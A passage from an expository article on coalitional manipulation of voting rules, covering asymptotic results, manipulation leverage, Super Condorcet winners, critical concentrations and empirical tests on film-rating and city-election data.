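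The new algorithm makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting of the variables unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

### Looking for typical elections

These questions about running time concern worst-case elections. Conitzer and Walsh warn that NP-hardness results may "lull us into a false sense of security" if the difficult cases never arise. The searches for IRV ballots and the simple methods for Borda already suggested that the manipulation problem is easy to solve in random elections under those two rules. Both rules might have some special weakness, so researchers also looked for arguments that cover many rules at once.

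In 2007 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a greedy method for any rule that gives candidates scores. Under Borda, it needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum. Under other such rules, it is a heuristic and may miss a set of ballots that would have worked.

Conitzer and Sandholm's method of 2006 does not depend on scores. The coalition tries out some arbitrary ballots and notes the winner, say b. Then, for each other candidate in turn, it tries ballots on which every member ranks that candidate first and b last. With m candidates this takes only m counts. The method finds every candidate the coalition can elect if two conditions hold:

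1. The coalition can elect at most two different candidates.
2. If the coalition can elect a candidate a at all, then b does not win when every member ranks a first and b last.

If a can win, the second condition implies that b loses in the trial for a. Nobody else can win, so a wins.

Either condition can fail. In the five-voter election with two manipulators, the coalition can elect a, b or c under Borda. If both members vote a > c > d > b, as the method allows, a only ties with c at 10 points. They have to vote a > d > c > b, but the method does not favor that order. The second condition fails in the IRV election with ten fixed votes, where an eleventh voter wants a to win. She can elect only a or b, but if she ranks a first and b last, b wins. The method still shows that a can win, because her ballot in the trial for c happens to be c > a > b, which elects a.

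Conitzer and Sandholm argued, with support from simulations, that a coalition that can change the result can usually choose between only two possible winners. This is plausible for a small coalition, because it can change the result only when the race is close, and three candidates are rarely all close to winning.

Other results, called quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concern how often a single voter can gain from a false ballot. Friedgut and colleagues proved an early one for three candidates, and in 2012 Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz extended it to three or more. They showed that if a rule differs from every nonmanipulable rule on at least a share ε of all profiles, then a uniformly random profile is manipulable with probability at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n, m and 1/ε.

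The polynomial may be very large. According to *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022), these theorems gave a bound of order 1/n⁶⁷ for a single manipulator, which is about 10⁻¹³⁴ with a hundred voters. The bound excludes rules under which the chance of manipulation falls exponentially as the electorate grows, but it does not show that opportunities are common in electorates of realistic size. It also does not measure how hard it is to find the false ballot. Rare opportunities make the decision problem easier on average, because an algorithm that always answers "no" is then almost always right.

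All this evidence relies on simplified models of random votes, usually Impartial Culture. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) accept that real elections may look different but still consider such results useful. They argue against the claim that some good voting rule is hard to manipulate on average whenever the votes come from a rich enough distribution. If manipulation is easy for uniform votes, defenders of the claim need a technical reason to exclude the uniform distribution.

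### Why the square root of n matters

A coalition's chance of manipulating an election depends mostly on its size. Condorcet remarked in 1785 that each voter has very little influence in a large single-stage election, and a short calculation shows how a group's influence grows with its size.

Suppose n fixed voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. Each vote moves the margin by +1 or −1, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent votes add, so the margin has variance n and standard deviation √n. A coalition of B voters can move the margin by B in either direction, so it decides the result whenever the margin is smaller than B. For large n, the margin follows a bell curve, which gives these chances.

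| Size of the coalition | With 10,000 fixed voters | With 1,000,000 fixed voters | Chance that the coalition decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01√n | 1 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 0.1√n | 10 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.5√n | 50 | 500 | 38% |
| √n | 100 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 2√n | 200 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 3√n | 300 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

In an electorate of a million, a hundred voters seldom matter, but three thousand, or 0.3% of the total, nearly always do.

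With more candidates, the number of manipulators needed is still a multiple of √n, and only the multiple changes from rule to rule. Suppose there are three candidates and every ranking is equally likely. Under Borda, the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard deviation of √(2n), and one manipulator can change it by 2 points, so closing a typical gap takes about 0.71√n manipulators. Under plurality, the standard deviation is √(2n/3) and one manipulator can change the difference by 1 point, so it takes about 0.82√n.

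Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that under positional scoring rules, as n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n almost surely cannot change the winner, while a coalition much larger than √n can almost surely elect anyone it likes. In 2008, Xia and Conitzer extended this to generalized scoring rules, in which the winner depends only on the outcomes of finitely many comparisons between weighted totals of the ballots. This class contains almost every common rule. Conitzer and Walsh conclude that one can often judge an instance of UCM just by comparing the size of the coalition with the size of the electorate.

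Mossel and colleagues then studied coalitions of exactly c√n voters, for a constant c. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The number of candidates is fixed.
- The rule treats all voters equally.
- The voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which every ranking has at least some fixed probability δ.
- Every candidate wins with at least some fixed probability ε, however large the electorate.

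The last assumption matters most, because it excludes electorates with a favorite. Suppose each of a million voters prefers x to y with probability 51%. The expected margin is then 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. A coalition of 3,000 voters who prefer y would almost never succeed, and it would need about 20,000 members to do so. When one candidate is ahead on average, the coalition size needed is proportional to n rather than √n.

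Under the four assumptions, Mossel and colleagues proved that a coalition can almost certainly elect any candidate if c is large enough. The main step is to show that if a candidate wins on a fixed share of random profiles, then changing only about √n ballots makes that candidate win on almost every other profile. With three equally strong candidates, for example, changing at most 2.9√n ballots is enough to elect a given candidate on at least 99% of profiles, whatever the rule. A coalition can make the necessary changes if enough of its members hold each of the possible rankings.

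The guaranteed c is very large because enough members must hold each ranking. For three candidates under Impartial Culture and a success rate of 98%, their formula gives c ≈ 572. In an electorate of a million, that means a coalition of 572,000, already a majority. The theorem describes how the chance behaves in the limit, and real coalitions can succeed with far fewer members, as the two-candidate table suggests and as Walsh found for IRV.

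Mossel and colleagues also proved that, for generalized scoring rules, the chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. In many computational problems, the hardest cases lie at a sudden jump between "almost always yes" and "almost always no", while smooth transitions tend to accompany easy problems such as coloring a network with two colors. They therefore take their result as a sign that UCM is seldom hard in practice, even for coalitions of about √n voters.

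That inference is an analogy with other problems, not a proof. The theorem also fixes the number of candidates, and UCM is in P in that case. So it does not contradict any entry in the table, and it leaves open what happens when the number of candidates grows with the number of voters. The theorem is stronger evidence about how often a coalition can succeed, which NP-completeness does not address.

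Unlike some of the hardness proofs, the √n results depend little on ties. A tie that a few extra votes would break makes no difference to a coalition of c√n voters, and the theorem holds for any tie-breaking rule.

### The same formula for many rules

Before Xia's paper, the chance that a small group could succeed was known precisely for very few rules. For one manipulator under Impartial Culture, many rules had an upper bound of order 1/√n, but the best lower bound for IRV and most scoring rules was of order 1/n⁶⁷.

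Xia closed this gap and let the coalition's size vary. The question is whether a profile is coalitionally manipulable (CM) by at most B voters. For a fixed number of candidates and a large electorate, the chance under Impartial Culture is of the order of

min(B/√n, 1).

This means the chance lies between two constant multiples of that expression. Each additional manipulator raises it by about the same amount, of order 1/√n, until the coalition has about √n members. The result covers the scoring rules, IRV and many others, and it holds well beyond Impartial Culture. In Xia's model, an adversary tries to make manipulation as likely as possible by choosing a distribution for each voter from a set in which every ranking has some minimum probability. If the adversary may also alter a fixed share of the votes after they are drawn, however small, the chance no longer shrinks as the electorate grows,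 because a fixed share of n votes is far more than √n and lets the adversary create a close race.

Durand points out that this result cannot be used to compare voting rules. If a coalition of √n voters succeeds in 5% of elections under one rule and in 60% under another, both chances have the same order, because the formula hides constant factors. Xia notes that these factors may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Comparing rules requires actual rates, and it can also be done without limiting the coalition's size.

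The formula does show that the hardness results in the table are a poor guide to how often a coalition can succeed. Manipulation is computationally easy under plurality for any coalition, hard under Borda for two or more manipulators, and hard under IRV even for one. Yet as the electorate grows, a small coalition's chance of success shrinks at the same asymptotic rate under all three.

Some goals are much harder to achieve than others, and Xia's method can measure this too. Suppose that the coalition wants to elect the candidate who would otherwise come last. Under every whole-number scoring rule except veto, the chance is then of the order of

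min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1).

The last candidate can win only if all m candidates are nearly tied, which requires m − 1 gaps to be small at once. With a million voters and ten manipulators, B/√n is 0.01, and the formula gives a probability of one in ten thousand for three candidates and one in a million for four. This supports Conitzer and Sandholm's claim that small coalitions can usually elect at most two candidates, because a third possible winner requires a second small gap. The claim is false when the coalition is much larger than √n, but the decision is still easy because the coalition can almost certainly elect anyone.

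### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare voting rules without a probability model. They consider a voter who could either work out a false ballot or spend the same effort driving like-minded neighbors to the polls. They ask how many neighbors she needs to bring to be sure that voting honestly does at least as well as her best lie.

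Here is their example with thirteen voters and four candidates.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the possible liar) | a > b > c > d |
| 1 | d > a > b > c |
| 3 | b > c > d > a |
| 3 | c > d > a > b |
| 5 | d > c > b > a |

If everyone votes honestly, d wins under both Borda and IRV. Voter 1, who likes d least, can make c win under both rules by voting c > a > b > d. Honest voters who share her ranking have very different effects under the two rules.

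| What voter 1 does | Borda | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| votes honestly | d beats c 27–26 | d beats b 9–4 in the final |
| lies | c beats d 28–27 | c beats d 7–6 in the final |
| brings one honest copy | c and d tie 27–27 | d beats b 9–5 in the final |
| brings two honest copies | c beats d 28–27 | the result depends on the tie-break |
| brings twelve honest copies | a wins | a wins with 13 of 25 first places |

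Under Borda, two copies are enough. Under IRV, the tie-break can keep d in front until a is close to a majority, so she needs twelve copies to get a result at least as good as the one she gets by lying, however ties are broken.

Berker and colleagues define a rule's manipulation leverage as the smallest number k such that k or more honest copies are enough in every election with n voters. The next table gives the leverage of some rules for n voters and m candidates, with the values for 1,001 voters and four candidates.

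| Rule | Leverage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Maximin | about (m − 2)n/(m − 1) | about 667 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | between (n − 1)/2 and n − 1 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Copeland | n − 2 or n − 1 | 999 or 1,000 |
| Black, IRV, plurality with runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |
| Veto | no number is enough | – |

To prove Borda's upper limit, suppose that a lie elects x, and let y be any candidate the voter ranks below x. Her honest ballot already gives x at least one point more than y, and no ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more than y, so the lie improves x's position against y by at most m − 2 points. Each added copy of her honest ballot improves it by at least one point, so m − 2 copies help x against every such y at least as much as the lie does. The winner must therefore be x or someone she likes even better.

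Under plurality, honest copies can be wasted on a weak favorite. Suppose c and d each have 500 votes and the tie-break favors d. One more voter prefers a, then c, then d. She can elect c by voting for c. If she votes honestly for a, it takes 500 additional copies of her ballot for a to overtake c and d. Under veto, honest copies may never help. If she ranks a > b > c, every honest copy puts c last and gives a and b one point each. When a and b are tied ahead of c and the tie-break favors b, no number of honest copies will elect a, but one false ballot with b last will.

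Berker and colleagues also proved that Borda's result is the best possible in one sense. For any rule that treats voters equally and under which every candidate can win, if a fixed number of honest copies is always enough, however large the electorate, that number is at least m − 2. This is a numerical counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows only that the number cannot be zero. Among positional scoring rules, either Borda or plurality always has the lowest leverage, and plurality has it only when the number of candidates exceeds about half the number of voters.

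Leverage that does not grow with the number of voters also helps when every voter faces the same choice. If each voter under Borda can either lie or add m − 2 honest copies of her ballot, adding the copies is never worse for her than lying, whatever the others do. Under a rule where leverage can grow with the number of voters, everyone voting honestly may not be an equilibrium, even with three voters and no matter how many copies each is offered.

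Voting rules rank very differently by leverage than by hardness. Manipulating IRV is NP-complete for a single voter, but its leverage is n − 1. Under Borda, one voter can find her best lie with the greedy method, but the lie is never worth more than m − 2 honest votes. Berker and colleagues connect the two measures by arguing that a voter gains nothing by lying if working out the lie takes more effort than recruiting as many honest voters as the leverage. Hardness increases the effort of lying, while low leverage reduces the effort of recruiting enough voters instead. Because IRV's leverage is so high, the computation would have to be very hard to deter her.

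Leverage, like NP-completeness, describes the worst case. A single election in which a lie is worth 1,000 votes gives IRV a leverage of at least 1,000, even if such elections almost never occur. Leverage also concerns one voter's lie rather than a coalition's.

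## How often a coalition could succeed, rule by rule

The CM rate measures how common coalitionally manipulable (CM) profiles are, whereas leverage describes the worst election possible under a rule. The coalition may include any voters who prefer the new winner, and its size is not limited as it is in Xia's formula. The rate depends on the rule and on the set of profiles, which may come from real elections or from a random model.

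### When every ranking is equally likely

With three candidates under Impartial Culture, almost every large profile is coalitionally manipulable (CM) under both plurality and Borda, because all rankings are about equally common. Suppose there are 600 voters, 100 for each ranking of w, x and y, and the tie-break elects w. Under plurality, the 300 voters who prefer x to w can all put x first, and x then beats w by 300 to 200. Under Borda, they can all vote x > y > w, which gives x 700 points, y 600 and w 500. In a random electorate of n voters, the six groups differ in size only by amounts of order √n, while the margins in this example grow in proportion to n, so the same manipulations almost always work when n is large.

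De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, credit Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush with proving in 1996 that the CM rate under Impartial Culture approaches 1 for maximin and for every positional scoring rule except veto. With three candidates, Kim and Roush proved the same for Coombs, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places. The limiting CM rate under Impartial Culture therefore does not distinguish these rules. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, compared scoring rules by the size of the coalition needed. They found that the comparison is quite different with five or six candidates than with three or four.

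Veto is an exception because a coalition cannot remove last places from its own candidate x. Voters who rank x last do not prefer x to the winner, so they do not join the coalition. If x has more last places than the average of n/m, some other candidate has fewer, and x cannot win. If x has fewer than the average, a coalition under Impartial Culture almost always has enough votes to give every other candidate more last places than x. A large profile is therefore almost always CM when at least one candidate besides the winner has fewer last places than average.

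With three candidates, either one or two are below the average, and the two cases are equally likely in the limit, so veto's CM rate approaches 1/2. With four candidates, a similar calculation gives about 0.82. The other exception Kim and Roush found is the rule now named after them, which in each round removes all candidates with more last places than average. It has the same limit as veto.

In 1999 Dominique Lepelley and Fabrice Valognes found another exception, plurality with runoff when there are three candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that with four or more candidates, the CM rate under this rule also approaches 1.

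The proof uses a coalition that splits its first-place votes between two candidates. Suppose there are 2,400 voters and four candidates, every ranking is equally common, and c wins on the tie-break. Each candidate has 600 first-place votes, and 1,200 voters prefer a to c. These 1,200 voters form the coalition. When they vote strategically, 840 of them rank a first and the other 360 rank b first.

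| Candidate | First places from other voters | From the coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| b | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| c | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| d | 300 | 0 | 300 |

So c misses the runoff, and a beats b by 1,240 to 1,160. In general, the share of the coalition that supports a must be above 2/3, so that a wins the runoff, and below 1 − 1/m, so that b reaches it. With four candidates, the share must be between 2/3 and 3/4. With three candidates, both limits are 2/3, so no share meets both conditions, and small random differences between the groups decide whether the coalition succeeds.

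### Super Condorcet winners

Under IRV, dividing the first places this way is not enough. After d drops out, the count continues with three candidates, which is the case where the coalition has no room.

In 2025, Durand described the general obstacle by defining a Super Condorcet winner. A candidate c is a Super Condorcet winner if, in every group of k ≥ 2 candidates that includes c, more than n/k of the n voters rank c above everyone else in the group. When k = 2, this means c beats each rival head to head, so a Super Condorcet winner is always a Condorcet winner.

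Peter is one in the eleven-voter election. He beats both Paul and James 6 to 5, and his four first places are more than a third of the total.

If c is a Super Condorcet winner, c wins under IRV and the profile is not CM:

1. To elect some x, a coalition must get c eliminated in a round in which x is still in the race.
2. The voters who rank c above all the remaining candidates prefer c to x, so none of them is in the coalition.
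3. Their ballots alone give c more than the average number of votes in that round, so c cannot be last.

An IRV profile can be safe without a Super Condorcet winner, but De Panafieu and colleagues proved that such profiles become vanishingly rare under Impartial Culture as the electorate grows. Suppose three candidates remain and 3,000 voters are split among them, with 990 for the eventual winner c, 1,040 for b and 970 for d. The average is 1,000, so c is not a Super Condorcet winner. If 25 of b's voters who rank c last move d to the top, the counts become 990 for c, 1,015 for b and 995 for d, and c is eliminated. If c had more than 1,000 votes, b and d could not both finish ahead of c.

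With more than three candidates, a second group of manipulators must first remove every candidate outside the three. Under Impartial Culture, both groups are much smaller than the electorate because all the counts are close to their averages. Everyone in the coalition ranks c last, so they all prefer the new winner, whoever it is.

The CM rate of IRV therefore approaches the chance that there is no Super Condorcet winner. With three candidates, we can work this out by hand. Candidate c must do better than average in three counts: against a, against b, and in first places. In a large electorate, the three deviations from the average follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation between the two head-to-head counts is 1/3, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the count of first places. By the standard formula for three normal variables, all three are positive with probability

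1/8 + (arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2)) / 4π ≈ 0.277.

Each of the three candidates has this chance of being a Super Condorcet winner, and at most one can be, so one exists with probability 0.831. The limit CM rate of IRV is the remaining 0.169. An ordinary Condorcet winner exists with probability 0.912, so the extra condition on first places rules out only about 8% of profiles.

For m candidates, the corresponding integral has 2^(m − 1) − 1 dimensions, which is 8,191 for fourteen candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues estimated it numerically for up to fourteen candidates, and their results matched those of simulated elections.

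| Candidates | Limit CM rate of IRV | Limit CM rate of plurality with runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.785 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.933 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.962 | 1 |

Under Impartial Culture, the IRV rate stays below 1 for every number of candidates but approaches 1 as the number grows, so a coalition can usually manipulate even IRV when there are many candidates. But no candidate leads on average in this model, and researchers widely regard it as a worst case.

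### A favorite and a sharp threshold

Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed a less extreme model in 1967, now called Perturbed Culture. Each voter holds the same reference ranking, 1 > 2 > … > m, with probability θ, and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. θ is the concentration of preferences. At θ = 0 the model is Impartial Culture, and at θ = 1 all voters agree. For any θ above 0, candidate 1 is almost certainly the Condorcet winner in a large electorate. This is closer to real data, where Condorcet winners are very common.

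Durand used the model in 2025 to compare plurality, plurality with runoff and IRV. In a large electorate, the share of voters who hold each ranking is close to its expected value, so the expected shares are enough to determine when a coalition can succeed.

Under plurality, candidate 1 has a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. Any rival x is ahead of candidate 1 only on random rankings, and on half of those, so a share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer x. They can elect x if

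(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting terms gives θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). With five candidates, the limit is 3/13, or about 0.23.

In an electorate of 10,000 with five candidates and θ = 0.20, candidate 1 gets 3,600 first places on average, and about 4,000 voters prefer any given rival. The difference of 400 is more than four standard deviations, so a coalition can almost certainly succeed. At θ = 0.25, candidate 1 averages 4,000 first places and each rival has about 3,750 supporters, so a coalition can succeed in less than 1% of electorates. The range of θ over which the probability of success falls from almost 1 to almost 0 narrows as the electorate grows.

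The critical concentration is the value at which the fall occurs. A low value is good because a small lead for the favorite then prevents manipulation. Away from the critical value, the CM rate approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast as the number of voters grows. At the critical value, Durand's simulations of plurality suggest a limit strictly between 0 and 1, but nobody has proved this.

Under plurality with runoff, a coalition must lift two candidates, rather than one, above candidate 1 in the first round. This requires more voters, and the critical concentration falls to (m − 3)/(5m − 3), which is 1/11 for five candidates.

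Under IRV, the critical concentration is 0 for any number of candidates. In a group of k candidates that includes candidate 1, a share θ + (1 − θ)/k of the voters rank candidate 1 first within the group. When θ is positive, this share is more than 1/k, so candidate 1 is almost certainly a Super Condorcet winner in a large electorate. The rates in the table above, up to 0.962, apply only at θ = 0, where the candidates are exactly balanced.

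A rule need not have a single critical concentration. Durand's 2025 example uses plurality when the number of voters is even and plurality with runoff when it is odd, so for intermediate values of θ the CM rate keeps jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as voters are added. Durand's 2026 example uses a more familiar rule, Copeland with four candidates, where a tie earns less than a full point and a special tie-break protects candidate 1. The coalition has to make two rivals tie head to head, so for θ below 1/4 it almost always succeeds if the number of voters is even and almost never if it is odd.

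### Stronger kinds of Condorcet winner

Durand's 2026 paper extends the analysis to the other standard ranking-based rules. Candidate 1 is almost certainly the Condorcet winner, so if the rule always elects Condorcet winners, the coalition has to create false defeats for candidate 1.

Maximin scores candidates by their worst head-to-head contest. Suppose a coalition supports candidate 2.

1. Its members already prefer 2 to 1, so they cannot add to the share of (1 − θ)/2 that 2 receives against 1.
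2. They can rank 1 last. In the contest between 1 and a third candidate j, only the voters who prefer 1 to both 2 and j then still support 1. These are all the voters with the reference ranking and a third of the others, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3.
3. Candidate 1 stays ahead if θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2. Multiplying by 6 gives 6θ + 2 − 2θ > 3 − 3θ, or θ > 1/7.

If θ is below 1/7, candidate 2 wins. The number of candidates does not matter, because only the worst contest counts under maximin.

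The comparison in the third step can be generalized. A candidate c is a Pair-Safe Condorcet winner if, for any rivals x and y, more voters prefer c to both x and y than prefer x to c. Durand proved that a profile with such a candidate is not CM under maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze or Young's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. All four rules have a critical concentration of 1/7.

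Peter is not pair-safe. Four voters prefer him to both Paul and James, but five prefer Paul to him. If the two voters who rank Paul > Peter > James move Peter to last place, James beats Peter 7–4. Peter then gets 4 votes in his worst contest and Paul gets 5 in his, so Paul wins under maximin. Paul also wins under ranked pairs and Schulze. The original profile is safe under IRV because Peter is a Super Condorcet winner.

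Rules based on Borda scores add up the results of all the contests, so the coalition's false defeats accumulate. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 with a share of votes θ/2 above one half. The coalition can push candidate 1 below one half against each of the m − 2 other candidates, by (1 − 4θ)/6 each, provided that θ is below 1/4. Candidate 1 survives if the advantage over candidate 2 is greater than the sum of these deficits:

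θ/2 > (m − 2)(1 − 4θ)/6, which gives θ > (m − 2)/(4m − 5).

Durand calls a candidate who passes the general form of this test a Set-Safe Condorcet winner. When a profile has such a candidate, no coalition can manipulate it under Baldwin, Nanson or Kemeny. Kemeny's rule elects the top candidate in the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences between two candidates on the ballots. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who can become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates on ballots. It has the same critical concentration, but a coalition can sometimes manipulate it even when there is a Set-Safe Condorcet winner.

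The strongest condition in this series is that the profile has a Resistant Condorcet winner, a candidate c such that, for any two rivals x and y, more than half of all voters prefer c to both. No coalition for x can make c lose to y, so c remains the Condorcet winner whatever the coalition does. A coalition therefore cannot manipulate such a profile under any rule that always elects Condorcet winners. In the model, the condition requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4, so no such rule can be almost always CM at a concentration above 1/4.

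Black's rule reaches this upper limit, as do Copeland's rule with at least five candidates and Slater's rule with at least four. Slater's rule works like Kemeny's but counts the majority results that a ranking contradicts, instead of the individual preferences.

A Resistant Condorcet winner is always set-safe, and a set-safe candidate is always pair-safe, but none of these conditions makes a candidate a Super Condorcet winner. Durand gives an example with nine voters in which only one ranks A first. The other eight split their first places evenly among four rivals, and all rank A second. For any two rivals, five of the nine voters prefer A to both, so A is a Resistant Condorcet winner, but IRV eliminates A in the first round. The protection IRV gets from first places is therefore different in kind from the protection other rules get from head-to-head contests.

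### The rules in order

The table gives Durand's critical concentrations and their values for three, five and eleven candidates.

| Rules | Critical concentration | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
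| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 (Black only) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three candidates, the values for Slater and Copeland range from 0 to 1/4 depending on the tie-break.

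The ranking of the rules depends on the number of candidates. Plurality with runoff does better than maximin with up to eight candidates and worse with ten or more. Plurality does better than Black's rule with five candidates and worse with seven or more.

Borda's value is high because ranking candidate 1 last lowers its score relative to every other candidate's. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, five candidates and θ = 0.4. About 520 voters put candidate 1 first, but the 300 who prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1 can change the result by all voting 2 > 5 > 4 > 3 > 1. Candidate 2 then gets 2,700 points and candidate 1 gets 2,500. Under Bucklin, IRV or plurality, no coalition can defeat a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

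The calculation for Impartial Culture explains why the CM rate under veto approaches 1 for any θ between 0 and 1. When θ is positive, candidate m has more last places than average and every other candidate has fewer. At least one candidate besides the winner therefore has fewer than average, and a coalition can elect that candidate. With three candidates, the limit jumps from 1/2 at θ = 0 to 1 when θ is even slightly positive. The same jump occurs under Kim–Roush, but the rate falls to 0 above that rule's critical concentration.

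These groups do not match the classes of computational difficulty. Schulze is computationally easy to manipulate, while maximin and ranked pairs are hard, yet all three have the same critical concentration. Plurality and veto are both easy, but their critical concentrations with five candidates are 0.23 and 1. Manipulating IRV is NP-complete, and IRV also has the lowest critical concentration in the table. That value is 0 because successful ballots almost never exist once there is a favorite, regardless of how hard they would be to find.

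### Film ratings and city elections

Studies of real ballots since 1984 and simulations with random ballots had already found IRV to be among the rules least vulnerable to coalitions. Durand tested whether the critical concentrations also predict how the other rules rank in two collections of real preferences.

**Netflix.** Netflix users rated films from one to five stars. Durand grouped films that many of the same users had rated, treated the films as candidates and the users as voters, and obtained 2,243 elections with 3 to 11 candidates and at least 1,000 voters each. Many users gave two films the same rating, so Durand added random noise to break ties. The set of 11,215 profiles contains five versions of each election, each with different noise.

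The FairVote set comes from 162 American elections held under IRV, for offices such as mayor and city council member, with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. Most voters ranked only a few candidates, so Durand completed their rankings at random, in 62 different ways per election. This gives 10,044 profiles, but they represent only 162 elections.

A computer program then searched each profile for a coalition that could change the winner, or for a proof that there was none, and marked the profile undecided if it found neither. Under almost all the rules, few profiles remained undecided. The largest undecided shares were about 5% under Dodgson and 4% under Copeland in the FairVote set. The program could settle most of these elections, even under rules for which manipulation is NP-complete in the worst case.

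Durand's 2025 results for IRV are as follows.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Profiles that are not CM under IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| Profiles with a Super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |

Super Condorcet winners therefore account for 98% of the safe Netflix profiles and more than 99% of the safe FairVote ones. IRV's CM rate on Netflix stays below 12% for every number of candidates from 3 to 11, while its limit under Impartial Culture is 91% with eleven candidates. The Netflix rate is lower because real electorates usually have a favorite, and under IRV a small advantage for that candidate is enough to make manipulation unlikely. The FairVote estimate is less precise than the number of profiles suggests, because a rate of 3.7% corresponds to only about six of the 162 elections.

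The rules in each group of the table also had nearly equal CM rates. In both datasets, the rates within the maximin group differed by less than half a percentage point. The same was true of the Baldwin group, leaving aside the undecided Dodgson profiles. Within the Black group, the rates differed by at most one point on Netflix and by one to four points on FairVote, depending on how the undecided profiles are counted. The share of profiles without a Pair-Safe Condorcet winner was close to the CM rate of the maximin group.

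A test in Durand's appendix suggests that the rates within a group agree for reasons beyond the rules working alike. It uses the Viennot rule, which takes the two candidates with the fewest first places, removes the one who loses their head-to-head contest, and repeats. The rule's CM rates are very similar to those of the maximin group, even though a Pair-Safe Condorcet winner does not protect a profile under it and its critical concentration of 1/7 has a different cause.

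Most rules are CM less often in the FairVote set than in the Netflix set, partly because clear winners are more common there. About 41% of the FairVote profiles have a Resistant Condorcet winner, compared with 7% of the Netflix profiles. But the order of the rules is almost the same in both sets, and with five candidates it closely matches the order of the critical concentrations. The model also predicts that, as candidates are added, plurality with runoff becomes as exposed as maximin at nine candidates. In the Netflix data this happens between seven and eight. The model has no parameters to fit to the data, so the agreement is good evidence that a favorite's lead largely determines which rules are more exposed.

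Four rules fit less well.

- Coombs is more manipulable than the model predicts for every number of candidates.
- Bucklin does worse than predicted with three candidates and better with more.
- Veto and Kim–Roush have almost the same CM rates, although their critical concentrations differ. With few candidates, both are less manipulable than predicted relative to other rules.

Durand attributes the poor fit mainly to the lower places on the ballot. In Perturbed Culture, candidate 1 gets as many last places as each of candidates 2 to m − 1, and only candidate m gets more. In a real election, a popular candidate probably gets fewer last places than the others. If three candidates have 10%, 40% and 50% of the last places, only one is below the average, and no coalition can change the result under veto. Perturbed Culture almost never produces such a profile in a large electorate. A similar distortion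 affects Bucklin, because the model gives extra second places to candidate 2 and extra third places to candidate 3.

Durand has no explanation for why veto and Kim–Roush have nearly the same CM rates. Part of the reason may be that no coalition can elect a candidate with more than the average number of last places under either rule. If only one candidate in a profile is at or below the average, a coalition therefore cannot manipulate either rule.

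Durand suggests that the Mallows model might fit these four rules better. In that model, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it orders differently from the reference ranking. Preliminary work indicates that IRV's CM rate also falls to 0 there as soon as voters agree slightly.

The data are limited because film raters are not voters, and because incomplete FairVote ballots were filled in at random, which mostly affects the lower places. Those places matter greatly under veto, Coombs and Borda. The results also treat all recorded rankings as sincere, though some voters in those elections may have voted strategically.

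### Regret after the count

In the Borda example, 300 of 1,000 voters had to cast the same insincere ballot. In a city election, the same share of voters would include tens of thousands of strangers. One can object that if such coalitions never form, it does not matter how often they could succeed.

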